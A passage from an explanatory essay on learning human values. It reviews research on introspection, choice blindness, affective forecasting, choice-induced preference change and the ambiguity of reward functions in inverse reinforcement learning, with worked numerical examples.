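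Part of the mismatch in such studies may come from the test cases. Real patients are often both overweight and have high blood pressure, so a doctor might treat the two signs as interchangeable. If a researcher invents patients with only one of them, the doctor may switch between the signs, so his decisions show only moderate reliance on each. His rating of both as very important would then seem wrong, even though it fits his ordinary work.

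Newell and Shanks conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that the review understates the evidence and that, given how the mind is organised, what people know is likely to differ from what they can report. Settling this requires an experiment, rather than criticism of old studies, that measures how people choose and then checks their reports against the result.

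### A hundred choices between homes

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran such an experiment on choices that involve weighing several features. In each of 100 trials, participants chose between two rental homes, using a table that listed nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

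People's choices can reveal the process behind them. Suppose someone compares two homes on only two features, giving size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. Someone who weighs everything up multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results, but people often use one of three shortcuts instead.

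| How the person chooses | Home A | Home B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighs up both features | 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.64 | 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.48 | A |
| Looks only at size | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |
| Treats both features as equally important | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | B |
| Asks only which home is better on each feature, then weighs the answers | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

The researchers can't tell from one choice which of the three processes that favour A a person used, but they usually can from a hundred choices between varied homes. Some shortcuts can combine, which gives six possible processes. The researchers assumed that people usually but not always pick the home with the higher total. They calculated the probability of each choice with the same S-shaped formula that turns a reward model's scores into a probability of preference. If they multiply the difference between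 the totals by 5, for example, the formula predicts that someone who weighs up both features will choose home A 69% of the time. They then worked out which weights and which process best explained each person's choices. When they tested the method on simulated people whose weights and processes they knew, it recovered the weights almost perfectly and identified the right shortcuts for at least 80% of them.

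Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each feature. They also read a plain description of each shortcut and rated how well it matched what they had done. The researchers ran the experiment twice with homes and once with films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen, so their choices had a small real consequence.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
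|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and actual weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who correctly reported all three shortcuts | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes had looked at only one feature, so they could get a perfect score by naming it. But the correlations stayed high when these people were excluded. People knew much less about how they combined the features, although a guess would have been fully correct only one time in six.

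Morris and colleagues also tested Nisbett and Wilson's claim that outsiders can do just as well. They paired 421 new participants with people from the first and third experiments. Each observer saw all 100 of the other person's choices, answered the same questions about that person, and earned more money for more accurate answers. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below those of the people who had made the choices. Morris and colleagues think the most likely explanation for this gap is introspection, rather than what the original participants already knew about themselves, such as a dislike of small rooms. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they were judging.

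Experts underestimated the correlation for homes. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior academics were furthest off, with an average of 0.32. The experts were almost exactly right about how many people would correctly report all three shortcuts, with an average guess of 36%.

These were favourable conditions. The table named every feature, the choices had low stakes, and the researchers had told people beforehand to watch how they chose. Someone who decided to go by size had only to remember that decision. In ordinary life, people may respond to something they have no word for, and Morris and colleagues expect social choices to bring further difficulties, because people may not want to know what influenced them. The study also doesn't show that a person's report adds anything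 to a hundred well-modelled choices, because the researchers judged the report against those choices. Reports are likely to be most useful when a system has seen someone make only a few choices.

The accuracy of people's reports ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the researchers' measures reliably predicted it, including questionnaires about how much insight people felt they had, so an AI system couldn't tell whose reports to trust by asking people how well they know themselves.

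### Defending a choice one didn't make

The people in Morris and colleagues' experiment were explaining their own choices, but people also sometimes explain choices they did not make. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a 2005 experiment in which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the researchers handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but sometimes they used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. Participants missed roughly three-quarters of these swaps and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. The researchers called this choice blindness.

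*Magic on the Menu* describes a supermarket version in which shoppers tasted two jams from jars with a lid at each end, and the researchers secretly turned the jars over before the second tasting. It also reports that the trick with the faces works better when a person turns over the cards than when a computer shows the faces, which suggests that part of the effect comes from trusting that person.

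Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same idea with moral opinions, because people may not care much about a slight preference between two faces. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half the participants rated general principles, and the others rated topical issues, such as whether the state should be forbidden to monitor e-mail and internet traffic on a large scale to fight crime and terrorism. A patch of glue on the back of the clipboard then pulled off a strip of paper and exposed reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had given 8 to "forbidden" now found an 8 next to "permitted", which amounts to changing their answer from 8 to 2.

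Participants read out and explained three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. They pointed out 47% of the reversals, including some they mentioned only at the end, when asked whether anything had seemed wrong. 69% of participants missed at least one. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued clearly for the opposite of their own view at least once.

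The reversals that participants missed moved their answers by an average of 4.4 points on the scale, so these people weren't indifferent. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice a reversal, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than the rest.

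Hall and colleagues are reluctant to conclude that these people had no real opinions, since that would mean that about half of Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues in their country. The participants may instead have trusted the sheet more than their memory. It had their own marks on it, and the researcher read each answer back as a question, such as "so you do agree that…?", so they could easily have concluded that they had misread the statement the first time. The issues were also hard, and a person who leans towards banning surveillance can usually think of something to say in its favour. Even so, the participants who were taken in argued for positions they hadn't taken, and a listener who heard only those arguments would have misjudged what they had believed five minutes earlier.

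*People confabulate with high confidence* proposes that people invent explanations mainly when they had little basis for their decision, which would reconcile choice blindness with evidence of good introspection. This fits the stocking study and the finding that people notice more reversals of their stronger opinions. It fits less well with the cases where people didn't notice that their ratings had been changed from nine to one.

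How people are questioned also makes a large difference. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped participants describe how they had chosen. The interviewer took them back to the moment of choice and asked what they looked at first and what they noticed next, instead of asking why they chose as they did. Participants detected the swap in 80% of these cases. The interview may have worked partly by making them think about the chosen face for longer and so remember it better. That would still help anyone who wants reliable answers, but it isn't quite the same as gaining access to the reasons for a choice.

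Accepting a swap may also have lasting effects, since people tend to like things more after choosing them. Hall and colleagues think some participants might have kept their reversed opinions if nobody had told them about the trick.

### How will it feel?

In Nisbett and Wilson's study of the novel, students who had read the extract without the description of the crib wrongly predicted that the description would have made it more moving. In 1998 Daniel Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be in the years after learning whether they had tenure, a permanent academic job. The professors expected a refusal to make them much less happy for years. But former assistant professors from the same university who had been refused tenure were about as happy as those who got it. Gilbert and Wilson call this tendency to overestimate the emotional effect of future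 events the impact bias.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of the apparent bias came from the questions. For example, a researcher might ask a woman how happy she will be a week after an election if her candidate loses. She pictures the defeat and answers 3 out of 9. A week after the loss, the researcher asks how happy she is in general, without mentioning the election. She is on holiday and answers 7. Her prediction appears to be wrong by four points, but she might well have answered 3 again if asked how she felt about the election. Levine and colleagues tested this with an election and an exam grade, and found that people accurately predicted how strongly they would feel about the event itself. People overestimated its effect only when the later question was about their feelings in general, and they did so less when the researchers clarified the first question.

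Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the impact bias was real, arguing that Levine and colleagues had overlooked direct evidence of it and misclassified some of the earlier studies in their statistical review. Both groups agree that people tend to overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness, so the dispute matters less for value learning than it might seem. People need to predict their general happiness when deciding whether to take a job or move to another city. Levine and colleagues' results show that the same person may predict very well how they will feel whenever they think about the job. When a system asks "How happy would this make you?", the person could be making either prediction, and may not realise that the question can be understood in two ways.

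### When reasons get in the way

Asking people for their reasons before they choose can leave them less happy with what they pick. Wilson and colleagues (1993) let students choose a poster to take home, and had some of them first write down why they liked or disliked each one. The students who gave reasons were more likely than the others to pick a humorous poster over a reproduction of a painting, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with their choice. In an earlier experiment by Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991), students tasted and rated five strawberry jams. Their ratings had a correlation of about 0.55 with experts' rankings, but only about 0.11 among students who had to analyse their reasons.

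Wilson explains this by suggesting that people give the reasons that are easiest to think of and put into words, then temporarily change their preferences to match. It is easier to say why a picture of a cat is funny than why one likes a Monet. The posters are better evidence than the jams, because a student who disagrees with the experts about jam may just have different tastes, whereas the students with the posters were unhappy with their own choices.

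The evidence does not show that people should stop thinking about their decisions. In a well-known 2006 experiment, 60% of people chose the best of several cars after solving puzzles that distracted them, compared with 25% of those who had thought carefully about the cars. The researchers credited the difference to unconscious thought. Newell and Shanks object that it could equally mean the conditions made careful thinking go badly. They argue that if unconscious thought helps, distracted people should also do better than people who choose immediately, and few experiments have found both advantages. The studies of posters and jam concern matters of taste with little at stake, so they don't justify making major decisions, such as choosing a mortgage, on impulse.

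### What a value learner could ask

Suppose an AI system is helping a woman find a flat. After she has viewed a few, it could ask her how much each feature on a list mattered. Morris and colleagues' results suggest her answers would be a good guide, at least if she answered straight after the viewings and the list included the features she had responded to. The system should be more sceptical if she says she weighed everything up, because most people misreported at least one of the shortcuts. It could check by showing her a cheap, spacious flat on a noisy road. If she rejects it immediately, she may be judging flats on noise alone. Or it could draw up several sets of priorities and ask which one looks like hers, as Harries and colleagues did with the doctors.

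The system would need to be more careful with her opinions on larger questions. If it summed up her views incorrectly and asked, "So you think landlords should be free to refuse pets?", she might agree and give three reasons. The system would then have what looked like strong evidence for its own mistake. It would be safer to let her state her view again before showing her any summary, or to ask the opposite question on another day. If she agreed with both versions, the system should treat the matter as unsettled and avoid acting on either answer. It would learn very little from how strongly she says she feels about moral questions in general. A quick rating of a chatbot's answer comes with even fewer of these checks.

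When the system asks her for a prediction, it should specify exactly what she is predicting. She will probably answer "How annoyed will you be when the traffic wakes you?" better than "How happy will you be this spring if you live here?" Once she has lived there for a few months, the system could ask how happy she is and use the difference between her prediction and her answer when she next moves. If the choice is mostly a matter of taste, such as which of two flats feels more like home, the system should ask for her reasons after she has decided.

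Ben's answer about Carla will still be hard to interpret. A system could try something like Petitmengin's interview and ask him about last Tuesday, when a colleague asked why Carla had left her job and Ben changed the subject. It could ask what he thought of first and whether he was tempted to tell. His answers might reveal a loyalty that he would deny if the system asked him directly whether he still cared. But researchers tested the interviews on photographs of strangers, and Ben, who is still angry, may have reasons for not wanting to know.

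## Treating felt reward as evidence about one's own values

Suppose Ben says that Carla means nothing to him. If he is wrong, there must be a fact about what she means to him. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, argue that people have beliefs about what they value and use their brain's rewards as evidence for or against those beliefs. On this view, a pang when someone mentions Carla is evidence about Ben's values, much as wet pavement is evidence about the weather.

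### The argument, premise by premise

The first premise is that people have beliefs about their own values and revise them. Someone might say "I thought I wanted to be a barrister, but then I tried it", or admit that they chased promotion for years only because everyone else did. Wentworth and Lorell point out that such people are saying they were wrong about their values, not just that their urges have changed.

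This is the basis of their distinction between learning and learning about. An animal or a program learns when its behaviour adapts to its surroundings. It learns about something only if it has an internal picture of that thing and corrects the picture. For example, the mice that kept turning left after a low sound, simply because they had done so before, had learned. But the link between the sound and the turn didn't describe anything, so it couldn't be false in the way that a man's belief that he cares about power can be.

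The second premise is that revising a belief requires evidence. This is puzzling for values, because facts about how the world is don't by themselves show how it ought to be (the is-ought gap). The would-be barrister can learn the hours and the pay, but these facts don't settle whether he should value the work.

The third premise is that the brain's reward signal is not the same as the person's values. Wentworth and Lorell treat this as obvious, and most people would agree that a rush from a drug doesn't show that the person cares about the drug. But reward is clearly related to what people come to care about, so its role needs explaining.

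Wentworth and Lorell conclude that reward is the evidence. This would answer both questions at once, but they call it a natural guess, and it doesn't strictly follow from the premises. The first premise is also open to doubt. The barrister may have been wrong about how the work would feel rather than about what he valued, and that is a common mistake. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that they are using what people say about their values as a stand-in for the values themselves. They think the fact that people find it so natural to talk about beliefs of this kind is strong evidence. It is some evidence, but natural ways of talking can be inaccurate, as when people say the sun goes down.

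### Ant larvae as a Bayesian problem

The main example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. A diner tries it, enjoys it, and concludes that it is good. When someone tells her that she is eating ant larvae, she feels disgusted and thinks less of the dish. Someone else says that it is very healthy. She already values health, so she raises her opinion again without any new reward. Finally, she recognizes that she is automatically averse to putting insects in her mouth, so her disgust may reveal little about her values, and she partly reverses her earlier downgrade.

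Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". When an effect has two possible causes, learning that one of them is present makes the other less likely. A wet pavement suggests rain, but less so to someone who has just watched a street cleaner hose it down.

Wentworth and Lorell give no numbers, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose the diner starts with a probability of 0.30 that her values oppose eating the dish. If they do, she will feel disgust with probability 0.9, and if they don't, with probability 0.1. Once she feels disgust, Bayes' rule gives

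(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

She then realises that an innate reflex is active, which would cause disgust with probability 0.8 on its own. If the two causes work independently, she avoids disgust only when neither produces it.

| | Her values oppose the dish | They don't |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before any disgust | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Chance of disgust without the reflex | 0.9 | 0.1 |
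| Chance of disgust with the reflex | 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.98 | 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82 |

The calculation becomes

(0.30 × 0.98) / (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.82) = 0.294 / 0.868 ≈ 0.34

Her probability is almost back at 0.30, because with the reflex active she would probably have felt disgust whatever her values were. If she had felt no disgust, the probability would have dropped to about 0.05, with or without the reflex.

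Wentworth and Lorell regard explaining away as a real prediction of their theory, since people who treat rewards as evidence should show the usual patterns of reasoning from evidence. The prediction also separates their theory from the temporal-difference theory, in which the diner's estimate is a forecast of reward. Learning the cause of the disgust shouldn't change that forecast, because the larvae will be just as disgusting next time. Researchers could test this by telling half of a group of diners that disgust at insects is an inborn reflex, then comparing how willing the two halves are to order the dish again. The result would need careful interpretation, because some diners might order it just to avoid looking squeamish.

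### Real like a fictional character

If rewards are evidence, they must be evidence of something. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are real only in the sense that a fictional character is. There is no actual Harry Potter, but readers can learn things about him and be wrong about him, because the books and films consistently describe the same boy. Likewise, a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent way of valuing things compactly describes that person's rewards. They accept that people's rewards might not fit any such description, in which case sceptics would be right that there is nothing for beliefs about values to be about.

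The comparison gives Wentworth and Lorell a way to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing can alter a person's rewards for years, so they count as changes in values. Someone who thinks he wants power by any means, and then feels queasy about trampling on a colleague, has probably learned something about the values he already had. A drug rush is neither kind of change, and they compare it to a television screen that turns half blue. The viewer concludes that the set is faulty, not that the object on the screen has become a blue square.

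Heroin can also alter a person's rewards for years, so duration alone can't explain why addiction is a fault and pregnancy isn't. A commenter on the follow-up suggests that people learn early in life to accept some changes of values as legitimate, such as sexual desire at puberty, but not others, such as heroin addiction. That seems a fair description of how people think, but it makes values depend on a learned standard as well as on rewards.

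Another commenter brings up the rats that hated salt until they were short of it. Did their values change, or had they valued a balanced body all along? Wentworth and Lorell answer that it depends on which description of the rewards is more compact. The homeostatic formula, in which reward is the fall in a bodily drive, describes the rats' rewards both before and during the shortage, so by this test their values stayed the same.

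The larvae example is a problem for this test. An inborn aversion to insects produces disgust very reliably, so a compact description of the diner's rewards would surely include it. The follow-up defines values as whatever best describes her rewards, which would make the aversion one of her values, but the first post treats it as a separate cause that competes with her "actual values". Wentworth and Lorell need a further rule for deciding which parts of the description count as values.

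### The sadist and the drug user

Readers have also asked about a sadist who enjoys other people's pain but rejects this and never hurts anyone. He could reason as the diner does: if he knows that his pleasure is an inborn response, it is weak evidence that he values hurting people. Most people would want him to conclude this, but explaining away the pleasure only returns him to roughly his starting belief, as it returned the diner to 0.34. If he was 90% sure at the start that he valued cruelty, he would still be about 90% sure. Something else must have led him to reject it, such as sympathy for the victims or shame at what he imagines others would think. If those feelings are also rewards from inborn circuits, he could explain them away too.

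A commenter whose view is close to Byrnes's thinks that people don't sort their rewards by weighing evidence. Some drug users say that their drug is wonderful, and others that it is hijacking their brain. He thinks the difference is whether the thought of themselves taking the drug feels good or bad. He also describes someone who gives up on the evening's work and goes to bed because an allergy pill has made him tired. The person still treats going to bed as what he wants. Wentworth and Lorell reply that taking a drug and being someone who takes it are different things, so a person can have separate beliefs about the value of each. This makes the two accounts compatible, but an addict would still need to know which belief should prevail when they conflict.

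### Choosing one's own rewards

A third commenter imagines someone who stops feeling any reward, so that nothing excites or disgusts her. She then gets a device that lets her program any rewards she likes. If she programs the rewards herself, what can they be evidence of?

Wentworth and Lorell expect that she would mostly restore her old rewards, because she would still remember what she valued. They compare her to a company that loses its main database and rebuilds it from a temporary copy. Engineers would still call the database the authoritative record, because it normally is. The commenter still objects that in this case the woman's values determine her rewards, and he points out that people sometimes try to make the things they value more rewarding, as when someone saves a favourite podcast for the gym. Wentworth and Lorell are right that losing all one's rewards is very unusual, but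 saving a podcast for the gym is ordinary, and it suggests that people sometimes trust their beliefs about their values more than their present rewards.

Even a complete record of someone's rewards might not settle every question about their values. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to temperature in a simple mathematical model of a gas. Someone who knew the speed of every particle could estimate the temperature very precisely but not exactly, because in this model slightly different temperatures could have produced the same speeds. Temperature is still useful for predicting how the gas will behave. If values are similar, an AI system could learn a great deal about them and still be unable to remove all of its uncertainty.

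### Learning from one's own behaviour

In 1967 the psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory, the idea that people work out their own attitudes largely as an outsider would, from what they do. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, illustrate it with a woman who sees a brand of shampoo that she remembers buying. She assumes she had a good reason and concludes that she likes it. She had actually bought it because she was in a hurry or because it was on special offer. Her evidence is a past choice, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's diner uses a feeling. The theory also fits choice blindness, where people defend choices they never made.

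Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, thinks that rationalising changes people's desires and that this is often useful, whereas Bem held that only people's perception of their desires changes. When people rationalise, they act first and then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible. This is close to inverse reinforcement learning with oneself as the observed agent, except that the desires need not have existed beforehand. People construct them and then adopt them, and Cushman calls the result a useful fiction.

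Treating felt reward as evidence about one's own values can be useful because instincts, habits and social norms often reflect information that a person has never put into words. In Fiji, for example, a taboo stops pregnant and nursing women from eating certain kinds of seafood, most of them toxic. Most women follow it simply because it is the custom. A woman who asks herself why she avoids these foods may correctly conclude that they are dangerous, and then keep them away from her baby too. A person's other beliefs limit what they can conclude. In Cushman's example, someone who recoils from a snake can sensibly decide that snakes bite, but not that they shoot crossbows.

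Wentworth and Lorell treat an inborn reflex as a reason to discount disgust at the larvae. Cushman's argument suggests that the reflex could instead be a reason to take the disgust seriously, because natural selection may have favoured people who avoided eating insects. The diner can reasonably ignore the reflex because she knows that the dish is healthy, but a toddler who has just found a beetle is better off trusting it.

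Whether rationalisation helps therefore depends on how good a guide the source of the behaviour is. If the smoker lights up after lunch from habit and concludes that he must want the cigarette, he now has a desire to smoke as well as the habit he was trying to break. Cushman accepts that rationalisation can do harm in particular cases and claims only that it helps on average.

### Does choosing change what people like?

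If people construct desires from their actions, choosing between two equally attractive things should make them like the chosen one more. The psychologist Jack Brehm seemed to show this in 1956. In experiments like his, people rate a set of items, choose between two they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's to fall, a change psychologists call the "spread". They usually explained it by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions conflict. For example, someone who gave up a good radio for a toaster can ease that discomfort by deciding that the radio wasn't so good.

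*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) identified a flaw in free-choice experiments that had gone largely unnoticed for about fifty years. A choice also reveals what people already preferred, so their ratings of the chosen and rejected options can move apart even if nobody's preferences change.

Their clearest example is a 2007 study in which four-year-olds rated three stickers equally. Each child chose between two of them, and then between the rejected sticker and the third. The children picked the rejected sticker only 37% of the time, and the researchers took anything below 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But equal ratings rarely mean exactly equal liking. If a child picks sticker A over sticker B, three rankings are possible, from most to least liked: A-B-C, A-C-B and C-A-B. B beats C only in the first. If the three rankings are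 equally likely, children whose preferences never changed should pick B about a third of the time, close to the observed 37%.

Chen and Risen tested their criticism by asking 80 students to rank 15 art prints twice. Each student also chose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth, half before the second ranking and half after it. Among students who chose before the second ranking, the two prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places. Among those who hadn't chosen yet, the prints moved apart by 1.75 places in the direction of the later choice. Choosing can't have caused that second shift, and the difference between the groups was not significant.

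In this first study, students made a dozen choices and received only one of the prints they had chosen, so they may have had little need to justify any single choice. In a second study, 100 other students knew they would receive the print they picked. The average spreads were 1.94 and 0.94, and the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance. About half of the spread may therefore have come from choosing. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi, 2015) later showed that Chen and Risen's mathematical proof is incorrect as stated, although its result holds in a particular case. The art print results don't depend on the proof.

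Later researchers have used designs that avoid the flaw. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 such studies covering 2,191 participants. The average effect of choosing was 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and they found no sign that unpublished failures explained it. Another solution is to make the choice random. Cushman describes an experiment that tricked people into thinking they had unconsciously chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. They came to like the one they thought they had chosen, even though their preferences had played no part in the supposed choice.

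Alós-Ferrer and Granic tested for the effect with real money and no deception. Participants first chose between a target lottery and another that was obviously better or obviously worse. The researchers assigned the better or worse alternative at random, which in effect determined who would choose the target and who would reject it. Participants then chose between the target and a third lottery. One such pair was a 32% chance of £4.70 (otherwise £1.50) against a 38% chance of £3.70 (otherwise £1.70). There were eight pairs, and the main analysis covered 586 people. Those who had chosen the targets earlier picked them an average of 6.05 times out of 8, compared with 6.02 for those who had rejected them.

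The two sets of findings can be reconciled fairly easily. People don't need to justify choosing an obviously better lottery, and Alós-Ferrer and Granic say that they weren't testing difficult choices that involve a trade-off. A lottery is also fully described by its prizes and odds, while people have to imagine much of what a holiday in Greece would be like. Choosing probably changes preferences modestly, mainly when the options are close and people can think of new reasons for their choice.

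Some of those reasons may occur to people before they choose. Lee and Pezzulo (2026), in *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework*, describe someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally highly because both are tasty. Taste doesn't help her choose between them, so she considers health and takes the orange. Afterwards she rates the orange higher, because health is now on her mind. Lee and Pezzulo use snack ratings from 457 people to simulate choices like this, with a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to decide. If they are right, some of the change that looks like self-justification comes from thinking harder about the options. The woman's ratings alone would not show whether she has discovered how much she values health, as Wentworth and Lorell could say, or built a new preference, as Cushman could say.

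### What changes for a value learner

If people discover their values, an AI system can help. It could suggest that the diner try the dish again, and mention that her disgust may only be a reflex. Her early choices would be less reliable than her later ones, because she would still be learning what she cares about. More evidence should bring her and the system closer to the same answer, and the order of the questions shouldn't matter much. The system might sometimes be right about her values when she is wrong, which would make it more useful and also make overruling her more tempting.

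If people form their values partly by choosing, a system that asks them to choose can change what they value. Suppose a travel assistant asks a woman who likes Greece and Thailand equally to pick one. She picks Greece and comes to like it more, and from then on the assistant recommends Greek islands. Its record of her preferences is accurate only because its question changed them. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that, if the effect extends to economic choices, any method of measuring preferences through choices could alter the preferences it measures. The assistant's designers would then be partly responsible for what she comes to want, because they decide which options it offers her.

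People may also form their values at one age and discover them at another. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagines a child whose hard-working friends lead her to feel good about doing her duty. With different parents, she might have come to love solving puzzles instead. At thirty, she can still discover how much she values duty, even though that value came from her childhood.

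The travel assistant could use Chen and Risen's design to check whether its questions have this kind of effect. It would ask some users to choose between two similar destinations before rating them a second time, and others to choose after the second rating. If the ratings moved further apart among those who chose first, the assistant would know that asking had changed some people's preferences. It could then offer the woman Thailand again next year, and give her as much information about it as about Greece.

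## Why choices do not reveal a unique set of motives

A travel assistant that only watched what people booked would avoid changing their preferences through questions, but it would have to infer their motives from behaviour alone. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that fits the behaviour, but usually many reward functions fit equally well, and some imply opposite things about what the person wants. More data removes only part of this ambiguity.

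### Rewards that explain everything

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make a given behaviour optimal. If reward depends only on the state, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows, the person's action in each state must lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to:

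Σ P(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here a* is the action the person takes in state s, a is any alternative, P is the probability of reaching the next state s′, and V is the value of carrying on as before from there. If the reward is 0 everywhere, every value is 0, so both sides are 0 and the condition holds. The mechanic who spends his Saturdays in the shed is therefore behaving optimally for someone who cares about nothing, and the same would be true if he spent them in bed. A reward of 1 for everything also fits both behaviors.

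To rule out such answers, Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses a similar method, which maximises the gap between the observed behaviour and some behaviour that researchers know or assume to be much worse. Both methods rule out the all-zero reward by assuming that the person has strong reasons for what they do. If a mechanic only slightly prefers the shed to the garden, either method could overstate that preference.

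### Two mechanics with the same Saturdays

Reward functions that aren't trivial can also be impossible to tell apart. In 1999 Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described potential-based shaping, a way of changing a reward function without changing the best policy. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

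Each hour, a mechanic with a discount rate γ of 0.5 chooses whether to spend the next hour in the house or the shed. If he is contented, he gets a reward of 1 for each hour in the shed and 0 for each hour in the house. Now suppose we give the shed a potential of 4 and the house a potential of 0. Moving from the house to the shed then changes his reward by 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2, staying in the shed changes it by 0.5 × 4 − 4 = −2, and moving back to the house changes it by 0.5 × 0 − 4 = −4. The result is the reward function of a restless mechanic, who enjoys arriving at the shed, dislikes being there, and dislikes leaving even more.

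| What the mechanic does | Contented | Restless |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the house | 0 | 0 |
| Moves from the house to the shed | 0 | 2 |
| Stays in the shed | 1 | −1 |
| Moves from the shed to the house | 1 | −3 |

If the contented mechanic starts in the house, goes to the shed and stays there, his return is 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. The restless mechanic's return for doing the same is 2 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 1. Either would get 0 by never leaving the house. Once in the shed, the contented mechanic gets 2 by staying and 1.5 by going back to the house for an hour, while the restless one gets −2 by staying and −2.5 by going back for an hour. So both go to the shed and stay there.

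The trick works because each state's potential is added to the sum when the mechanic arrives and subtracted when he moves on. The potentials all cancel except that of his starting state, which he can't change. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends earlier results on this to continuous ranges of states and actions. In a fixed environment, behaviour determines the reward function only up to shaping and does not constrain rewards for things that never happen.

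*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled. If a man loses 1 point for each minute of his walk home, he should take the shortest route. If 2 points are added for each minute, he gains 1 point a minute by walking, so he should never arrive.

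### What mistakes reveal

Real people don't always pick the best option, so most methods allow for some noise. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of picking A over B follows the same S-shaped formula that reward models use, with the difference between the two rewards, r_A − r_B, multiplied by β (beta), a measure of how rational the person is:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r_A − r_B)))

At β = 0 people choose at random, and the higher β is, the more reliably they pick the better option.

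If a woman picks tea over coffee 73% of the time, the formula gives β(r_A − r_B) = ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Her choices determine this product, but not the separate values of β and r_A − r_B.

| Rationality β | Reward of tea minus reward of coffee | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | She mildly prefers tea and chooses fairly carefully |
| 0.1 | 10 | She much prefers tea but chooses carelessly |
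| −1 | −1 | She prefers coffee and tends to pick what she likes less |

Noise in people's choices can reveal more about their preferences. Someone who always picks the best of tea, coffee and water picks tea every time, so an observer never learns whether she prefers coffee to water. If she picks tea 67% of the time, coffee 24% and water 9%, her mistakes reveal the whole ranking. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If a person really is Boltzmann-rational, unlimited data on their behaviour reveals how their reward function ranks every possible policy in the environment where they were observed, whereas perfectly optimal behaviour generally reveals only which policies are best.

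Skalse and Abate also show that a system with the wrong value for β will still rank the options correctly, as long as β is positive. However, a system that assumes β is 1 when it is really 0.1 will estimate every difference between options at a tenth of its real size. The size matters when a system has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. If one flatmate opens the window 73% of the time and the other closes it 73% of the time, their choices don't show which of them cares more.

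We still couldn't tell the two mechanics apart if their choices were noisy. For both, going to the shed is worth 0.5 more than spending another hour in the house, so with β at 1, both would go 62% of the time.

### Dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes

The woman who prefers coffee but keeps choosing tea sounds absurd, and the standard model excludes her by requiring β to be positive. Her choices can't confirm that assumption. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how much depends on such assumptions. It divides a person into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's biases, including habits and cravings. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together.

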